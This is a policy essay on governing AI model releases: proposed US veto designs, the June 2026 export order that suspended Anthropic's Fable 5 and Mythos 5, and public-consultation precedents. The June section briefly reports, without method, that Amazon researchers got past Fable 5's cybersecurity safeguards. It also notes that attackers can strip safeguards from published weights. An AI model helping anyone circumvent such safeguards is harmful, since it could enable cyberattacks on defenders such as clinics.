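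Anthropic told reporters that the draft put its June framework into effect, but that description is generous, because the June text refers to "significant" risk and the October draft to "imminent" risk. This difference may be decisive for published weights. Attackers might need six months to remove a model's safeguards and build something with it, so the danger would be serious but hardly imminent while a judge could still prevent publication. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

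Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further than Anthropic's draft. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still debating how much power to give the government (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

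Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks and published her own principles in October. Under her principles, NIST would set safety standards that would also have to address open models, and government and private testers would examine models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the enforcement mechanism has not been negotiated yet, so it is unclear whether anyone could block a release.

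| Design | Who could refuse a release | Who would have to go to court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the company | Nobody before launch | A company proposal |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, in four situations | The agency, under one of the options | A company proposal |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | The Commerce Department | A company draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
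| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | The government | The company | No law; the talks stalled in September |

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### One failed test under three designs

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model plans to publish its weights on 1 March. In February, government testers confirm the evaluator's findings that three in ten clinics are vulnerable and that two months' access to the model would let them repair most of the weaknesses. There are 10,000 clinics, so 3,000 are vulnerable. An attack would cost each of them about $100,000, or about $300 million in total.

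Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI recommends that the company host the model for two months before publishing the weights. The company must disclose this advice and respond to it. It might give way because a newspaper prints the figure and hospital groups complain. But it could also reply that openness helps defenders, and publish on 1 March as planned. If CAISI had been busy with two other models in February and missed its deadline, the weights would go online without any official finding for the newspaper to print.

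Under Anthropic's October draft, the matter reaches a judge only if an evaluator, whom the company may pay, concludes that the danger is imminent and reports it to the Commerce Department, or if the department builds a case by itself. Damage of $300 million is well below the $1 billion threshold. Cancelled appointments do injure people, but the department would struggle to prove in advance that more than 50 would suffer serious injury, so the judge refuses the order. If the attack had cost each clinic $400,000, the total of $1.2 billion would have passed the threshold, but the department would still have had to show that attacks were imminent.

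Under the Senate negotiators' design, the government blocks publication and the company sues. The reported terms leave open whether the block stays in force during the case. If it does, the clinics get their two months even if the company wins. If the court lifts the block before ruling, the company publishes the weights and the final judgment no longer matters.

The design with a court in charge fails the clinics because its threshold is high and nothing stops the company from releasing the weights in the meantime. A regulator that has to sue is not necessarily weak, as American merger law shows. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, longer if officials ask for more information. To stop the deal, the government has to go to court, and it sometimes wins. It needs to show only that the merger may substantially lessen competition, and the waiting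 period keeps the companies apart while officials decide, because a completed merger is hard to undo.

### The case against a government veto

Opponents' first fear is that the companies would capture the regulator. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so a testing agency must hire their former staff and consult the companies about its methods. Khan thinks the benchmarks give more lasting influence than the law itself, because whoever decides which scores count as dangerous decides what the law forbids. Large firms could then easily comply with rules that a new competitor could not afford to meet.

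The usual protections against capture are published methods, waiting periods before staff move between agency and company, and a public body that makes the final judgment on each test. Burns's four days in office suggest how hard it is to balance independence with expertise. A ban on anyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test a model. But the risk of capture is a weak reason to reject a veto, because under a purely advisory system the company can ignore the regulator and has no need to influence it.

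Political favouritism is the more serious worry in 2026. An administration with a veto could approve its friends' models quickly and delay its critics' models with endless questions. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and Anthropic had good reason to want a court to check the executive's decisions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's control of powerful models as volatile.

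Yet all this happened without a licensing law. Politics still entered release decisions after the government refused to create a formal veto, because officials could use powers that Congress had written for other purposes, with few rules on how to treat one developer compared with another. Anthropic's June framework offers a better remedy than its October draft. It would let the agency act only on listed grounds, require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and subject its actions to fast court review. A legislature could adopt all three limits and still set a threshold well short of imminent catastrophe.

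Government testing can also delay useful models. If a model that finds security flaws is held for a month, defenders go without it for that month, while attackers may have something almost as good. A small agency could easily take four months instead of one. OpenAI proposes automatic permission when the deadline passes. This is sensible for hosted access, because CAISI can finish its tests after release and the company can still change or withdraw the model. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so under the same rule a staff shortage could lead to a permanent release before testing is finished. Khan's extension makes more sense for open weights, with a fixed limit so that officials cannot block a release by never finishing. Trusted partners could use the model in the meantime.

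The last objection is about freedom of speech, since releasing weights is a form of publishing and governments that license publications have a bad history. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it accepted that what the code does matters when the government wants to restrict it. Weights are further from ordinary speech because nobody reads them to learn an opinion, but researchers study and share them to make a point. Khan acknowledges that OpenAI's refusal to put one government censor between a company and its release protects something valuable.

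Where American law allows prior restraint at all, it limits how the government can use it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Until the court ruled, the censor could hold the film back only for a short, fixed period. A law on open weights could similarly let the government delay publication briefly, say for 60 days, and require it to convince a judge to extend the delay. In the clinics' case, the government would need to show a serious danger that two more months could largely remove. The company would know when it could publish unless the government proved its case, and the clinics would have had time to install the repairs.

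## What happened when the US government stopped a release in June 2026?

No law of that kind existed in June 2026, but the US government stopped a release without asking a judge. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in public use.

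### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners.

Before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials the launch date several times and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

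On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that export controls were a last resort. In both accounts, Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow, and the models stayed online.

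The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred only foreign nationals, including those working in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

### What an "is informed" letter does

Export rules usually apply to listed goods and technologies, and the Commerce Department changes the lists in public. With an "is informed" letter, the department can instead tell a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them.

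This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign national. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement applied even inside Anthropic's California offices because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

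Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

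Lawyers doubted that either ground covered a hosted model. Fable's users send and receive text over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The second ground also seems too narrow for the order, since the rule concerns foreign spies in named countries but the order applied even to a Canadian programmer.

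One argument for the government was that access to a model can, through distillation, pass on some of what its weights contain, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the department's authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But that would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

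No court decided whether the letter to Anthropic was lawful, so the next company to receive one will be just as uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned.

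### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, a cabinet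 secretary decided by name who could use Mythos 5, as Anthropic had done in April when it chose the first users of Mythos Preview.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, without defining when he could do so or offering notice, a hearing or an appeal if he did. The law firm had represented Legion, but the withdrawal letter does reserve that right.

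It is unclear how much those 18 days improved safety. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company says its tests showed that less capable models, including some from rivals, could produce the same results as Fable had for Amazon. It also says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, the danger was already small. The government has published no evidence of its own, so outsiders cannot rule out that it knew of a greater danger.

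### How the order does on the six questions

The department had more power over a release than any company board or evaluator has shown. It took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and Anthropic could not dismiss or ignore the people responsible.

Politics may have influenced the June export order. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right. Former AI adviser David Sacks denied any link between the two disputes. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful in August. That ruling concerned different measures and does not prove that anyone issued the export order out of spite.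 But Anthropic's supporters had reasonable grounds to suspect it, and the department gave them little evidence to test that suspicion.

It is also doubtful that the right people judged the evidence. Press reports attributed the decision to senior White House officials, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, saw no sign that experts at CAISI or the NSA had taken part (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Once And Future Fable #2*). Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the response was far out of proportion to it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

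The public learned the order's terms from journalists. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gave only a category of risk, foreign military intelligence, and no facts about how Fable created it. Officials had good reason to keep the bypass itself secret, but much less reason to withhold their standard for how serious a weakness must be before a model has to come down. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about that standard on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, including whether rival models had faced the same test, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return.

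Americans who lost the model had representatives who could write such a letter, but the foreigners whom the order named did not. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while it was testing them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Under the all-affected principle, these people had a strong claim to some influence, even if only a chance to tell the department what a sudden cut-off would do to a hospital.

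The episode looks better on correction, since the department reversed itself within three weeks. But it did so through private bargaining with a company that had pressing reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with Anthropic's stock-market listing. A small developer without daily contact with the commerce secretary might have waited much longer.

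This suggests that a release decision can lack legitimacy even when a public authority makes it. Elected governments get their authority over companies largely through law. When officials stretch an export statute to cover something Congress is still debating whether to include, the losing side has little reason to accept the instruction.

### Was there time for a hearing?

The defence of the order is that there was no time for a hearing, which takes weeks when both sides call witnesses. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the export lawyer's argument that the government should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. If the bypass had opened up everything Mythos could do, each hour the model stayed online might have given another attacker a working method of attack, and no later ruling could have undone that. According to Sacks's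 account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials first asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused.

That is a good argument for being able to act within hours, and Anthropic might have done better to pause when asked. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was foolish, agrees, and warns that next time the company may be badly wrong. Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

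But urgency excuses only the lack of a hearing beforehand. By 20 June the models had been offline for a week, the emergency was under control, and Anthropic still had no neutral body to hear its case. In American courts, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the judge must record why there was no time to notify them. The order normally expires within 14 days and can be extended once for good cause. A similar limit would not have delayed the export order in June, but the order would have lapsed on the 26th unless the department had persuaded someone outside it to extend it.

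Anthropic's reply on 12 June was compatible with such a rule. The company complied and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic gains from any process that gives it time to object. Its October draft bill would go further than a time limit, since the department would have to convince a judge before it blocked anything. For a true emergency, it seems better to let the department issue an order immediately and have a judge review it within two weeks. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security power to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Nothing catastrophic had happened by 12 June, so that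 power might not have covered Fable.

The letter also changed how other companies behave. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called this not quite the optimal process. The executive order signed on 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but a developer that has watched a rival lose its best product in an evening will treat a request almost as a command. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that laboratories may also become less open with the government about their models. That would be a bad outcome, because pre-release testing in the United States depends on their willingness to share.

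### If Anthropic had published the weights

Suppose Anthropic had put the weights of Mythos 5 online for anyone to download on 9 June, and Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter had still come on the days they did.

The letter could have forced Anthropic to take down its own download page and stop its staff from sending out more copies. With further letters, the department might have pressed American websites to remove their copies. By then the files would have been public for three days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face 3 million times a month, or about 300,000 times every three days. Fewer people could run a model as large as Mythos, but one copy on a server abroad would be enough to supply anyone else who wanted it. Lutnick could not have limited access to a hundred named organisations, and Anthropic's new classifier would not have helped, because it runs on Anthropic's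 computers.

The legal position would also have been weak. Export rules exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

Export control law is strongest before a model's weights are published. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, not merely access to it. A letter sent on 8 June to stop Anthropic from uploading the weights would have had a stronger legal basis than the letter it actually received, and it would have worked. The same letter sent four days later, after publication, would have achieved almost nothing.

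The department could not have written that letter on 8 June, though, because it did not yet have Amazon's report. Thousands of hours of testing before launch had not led anyone to stop the release, but two days of public use produced a warning that officials acted on. Whether or not they overreacted, this is a practical reason to host a model for a while before publishing its weights, since outsiders may find in the first week what the testers missed. But the order also gives some people a reason to want published weights. Several European politicians responded to it by calling for AI that no foreign government can switch off, and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is already that.

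## Does consulting the public give a release decision authority?

Consulting the public gives a decision authority only if the decision-maker waits for the answers and someone with power has to address them. AI developers have consulted the public several times, but no frontier developer is known to have made a release depend on the result. Anthropic released Fable 5 without consulting the public, and the Commerce Department took it away without doing so either.

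Public consultation can take several forms. In a stakeholder meeting, officials or executives hear from organisations they have picked, as the White House did when it showed three AI companies a draft of its testing framework. Anyone can respond to a written consultation, but most who do have a strong interest and the time to write. An opinion survey can reach a representative sample, but many respondents will have thought about the subject only briefly. In a citizens' assembly, perhaps a hundred people chosen by lot, much like a jury, receive briefings and discuss the subject for several days before they give their conclusions.

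### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on its housing programmes, thought that officials used the word "participation" to hide how little power they were giving citizens. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how far citizens could determine the result.

On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees. On the second, therapy, they treat residents' poverty as a personal failing to cure. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and speak, and may get a few seats on a board, but officials still decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, where they can bargain; delegated power, where they hold most of the seats; and citizen control.

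Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step towards power, but called it a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offered nothing more. Whoever writes the questions can settle much of the result in advance. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods, for example, kept finding that housewives most wanted small playgrounds, but the women had answered without knowing what else they could have. If they had known that free health insurance was a possibility, they might have ranked playgrounds much lower.

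The ladder measures only power, so it is an incomplete guide to legitimacy. Arnstein was writing about programmes meant to help residents, where it was fairly clear who should gain power, but this is less clear for a model release. A company that let its customers vote on each launch would rank near the top of the ladder, but the clinics' patients would have no more say than before, contrary to the all-affected principle.

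### What AI developers and the US government asked

| Exercise | Who took part | What it asked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023–24 | Ten teams with $100,000 each, from nearly 1,000 applicants; the teams found their own participants | How to gather public views on chatbots' behaviour, such as whether they should give medical advice | Prototype methods, and a new team at OpenAI to develop them |
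| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules a chatbot should follow | A research model; later, one principle in Claude's own constitution |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should give advice, and how human they should seem | Published results that Meta said would inform its work |
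| US consultation on open weights, 2024 | More than 300 written comments | The risks and benefits of open weights, and what the government should do | A report that advised against restrictions for the time being |
| OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Which answers from a model they preferred, and why | Some revisions to the rules for its models |

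OpenAI said at the start of its 2023 programme that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. It funded useful research into methods without transferring any power over those decisions.

The public constitution went further. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. Software called Polis grouped voters by their patterns of agreement and identified the statements that every group tended to support. Researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own version, though the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's version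 showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

That model was never a commercial product. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this exercise. One principle is a small result, but outsiders can trace it from the participants to a product.

Meta's forum gave people more time to think. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled the participants, gave them briefing materials, had them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then polled them again. This method shows what people think once they know something about a subject. But Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, three months before the forum met, and nobody could reverse that decision. The forum had the same fault as Arnstein's surveys about playgrounds,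 because Meta asked participants how a chatbot should behave but not whether to release the weights.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult and report on open weights, and one of the department's agencies took public comments for about a month. Its report, published on 30 July 2024, recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters, a week earlier. If the report had recommended restrictions, they would have come too late for that model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

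The effects of OpenAI's 2025 exercise were easier to see than those of the 2023 one. The company compared participants' preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and published which changes it would and would not make. The Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, a series of surveys on AI with participants in dozens of countries. Developers can learn from both projects how people want AI to behave, but neither lets participants decide whether to release a particular model.

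This narrowness is common. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite interview studies in which commercial laboratories tended to prefer quick consultations on narrow questions to letting the public help define the problem. They add that a company may unintentionally leave contentious subjects off the agenda, because deadlines are tight and nobody yet knows all the important uses of a general-purpose model. But the company still decides what it asks, who answers and which recommendations are feasible.

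### The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The city's building rules required a public meeting. Harvard announced it in a local newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Few people came, but Harvard could truthfully have said that it had consulted the public.

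But several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings. The council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked for a review board.

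A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) describes how James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and few of those who understood it had an open mind. Instead, he chose residents from different parts of the city, including a nun, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor. None had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

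The board could only advise the city's health commissioner, but it could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans, and hire scientific consultants with the city manager's approval. It met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The members then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work to Dalton.

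On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make the board's conditions law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to use weakened host organisms in the riskier permitted experiments, test organisms for antibiotic resistance and monitor workers' health. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. The ordinance banned the most dangerous class of experiment. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

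The rules hindered some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work that national guidelines allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. The board also overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate ignored it and was almost entirely about accidents. A release board for AI would need to consider misuse as well as accidents.

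Even so, companies came to value the rules. Scheffler quotes an internal document from the biotechnology firm Biogen, which preferred Cambridge in 1980 partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns remained uncertain. Biogen also helped to revive the ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway, so the rules are not the only reason they came, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry out.

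The board ranked low on Arnstein's ladder because it had no formal power to decide. Its advice had influence because the laboratories had stopped the disputed work while it deliberated, and because elected councillors had to vote on the result. Scientists who disliked the ordinance could lobby the council to amend it. The same hundred hours of work would have given the decision very little authority if Harvard had commissioned the board itself, started the experiments in the second month and promised to consider its findings.

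### Britain's vote on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause serious disease. Mitochondrial donation combines the nuclear DNA of the intended parents with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so Britain was also deciding for people not yet born, who could not take part.

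It was clear from the start that Parliament would decide. *Research into Policy* explains that when Parliament revised embryology law in 2008, it included a power to permit such treatment later through regulations that it would have to pass. An expert panel then reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, while the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), sought the public's views.

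The HFEA consulted the public in several ways. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015) describes workshops in three cities, where a varied group of 30 participants met twice, and almost 1,000 face-to-face interviews across 175 locations. The HFEA also held two open meetings, and 53 people attended the one in London. According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, workshop participants first learned about the disease and the treatment, then returned later to debate the ethics.

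The strands of the consultation did not all produce the same result. *Three-Parent Children in UK Possible After HFEA Report* (Cook, 2013) records that Lisa Jardine, who chaired the HFEA, saw "broad support" for the treatment. But according to BioEdge, which published Cook's article, the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group, pointed out that most people who answered the online survey opposed the treatment, and it accused the regulator of misrepresenting the result. Both descriptions could be accurate, because anyone could fill in the online form and committed opponents had more reason to do so than people mildly in favour. Still, a regulator that decides how to weigh the strands only after seeing the answers will invite this accusation. It could avoid most of the trouble by publishing the weighting first.

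*The ethical challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques* recounts that the Department of Health consulted again in 2014, this time on draft regulations. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics still needed a licence, and the HFEA had to approve each patient's treatment. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

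Haimes and Taylor (2017), in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, found that people had overstated the quality of the British debates, and identified ten subjects that needed more clarity and depth. If they are right, the decision was less well informed than its admirers believe. It was still legitimate because its authority came mainly from Parliament, which could have refused and whose members had to defend their votes. The consultation gave those members a better idea of what the public thought and exposed some of the ethical objections before the vote.

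The slow start also meant that the HFEA could have refused to approve further treatments if the first children had developed serious problems. A company can similarly withdraw an AI model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### Consultation without power

Arnstein's article reproduces a French student poster from 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate, you participate" and ending with "they profit". The objection is that consulting people without giving them influence does more harm than not consulting them, because the people in charge can then claim to have considered every side. A company that has held a forum with 1,500 people can cite it when a legislator proposes a law. The participants have given up a weekend, and the company can use their participation to support a decision they may have opposed.

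Supporters of consultation reply that people who live with a decision often know things that the decision-makers do not. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

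Similarly, when Biogen came to Cambridge, the review board reconvened in 1980 and found that wooden sewers served many of the buildings near the company's site. The sewers were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements, which microbiologists wouldn't necessarily have known. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. Small clinics could likewise tell a developer about their old booking software without having a vote on the release.

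A citizens' assembly could help with a question that an evaluator's expertise cannot settle, such as whether everyone else should wait two months for a model's weights while clinics make their repairs. Ordinary people can understand that choice once they have the figures, and members drawn by lot have no product to sell. A developer or regulator would learn more from their answer than from another survey about how chatbots should behave. However, an assembly of Americans would have no mandate from people in other countries.

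Better information makes a release decision wiser, which is a good reason to consult the public, but it doesn't give the decision authority. The company still decides, and people who disagree have no new reason to accept its judgement. Consultation becomes a pretence when the company describes it as democratic control.

### Does consultation persuade people who did not take part?

Only a tiny share of the public can attend an assembly, so a company or government that hopes for wider acceptance needs everyone else to trust the process. Researchers have tested whether they do by describing decisions to survey respondents and randomly varying how each decision was made.

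Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, ran an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, that deliberates on behalf of the rest. Respondents gave more political support when the government had adopted a minipublic's recommendations in full than when politicians had decided alone. They gave less support when the government had rejected the recommendations than when politicians had decided alone. A developer that holds an assembly and then overrides it may therefore have less public support than one that never holds an assembly.

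Fair procedures may do less to make people accept a decision than their advocates hope. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) combined many experiments and found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended overwhelmingly on whether they liked the outcome. Fair procedures helped, but much less. Someone who badly wants a model's weights will probably not accept a refusal merely because members of the public deliberated over it.

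Neither study was about AI, and both measured only perceived legitimacy. Reading about an imaginary decision is also a weak substitute for living under a real one. But the studies give companies a practical reason to say in advance what they will do with the public's answers. People can then judge whether a company kept its word, whatever they think of the outcome.

### A right to object

Cohen and Suzor propose a different remedy. They argue that a company that claims to serve the public interest should also let the public contest its decisions, because people disagree about what that interest is and even a good discussion can leave someone out. Objectors could then choose the subject and timing, which the company controls in a consultation. The women in Arnstein's example could have demanded health insurance without waiting for it to appear in a survey.

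Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for challenging a company's decisions. People need to be able to organise, since one clinic cannot easily challenge a company worth a trillion dollars, though an association of 10,000 clinics might. Power has to be divided so that someone other than the company can rule on objections. Objectors also need information from sources the company does not control, such as an evaluator's report. Cohen and Suzor do not think everyone should be able to challenge every decision.

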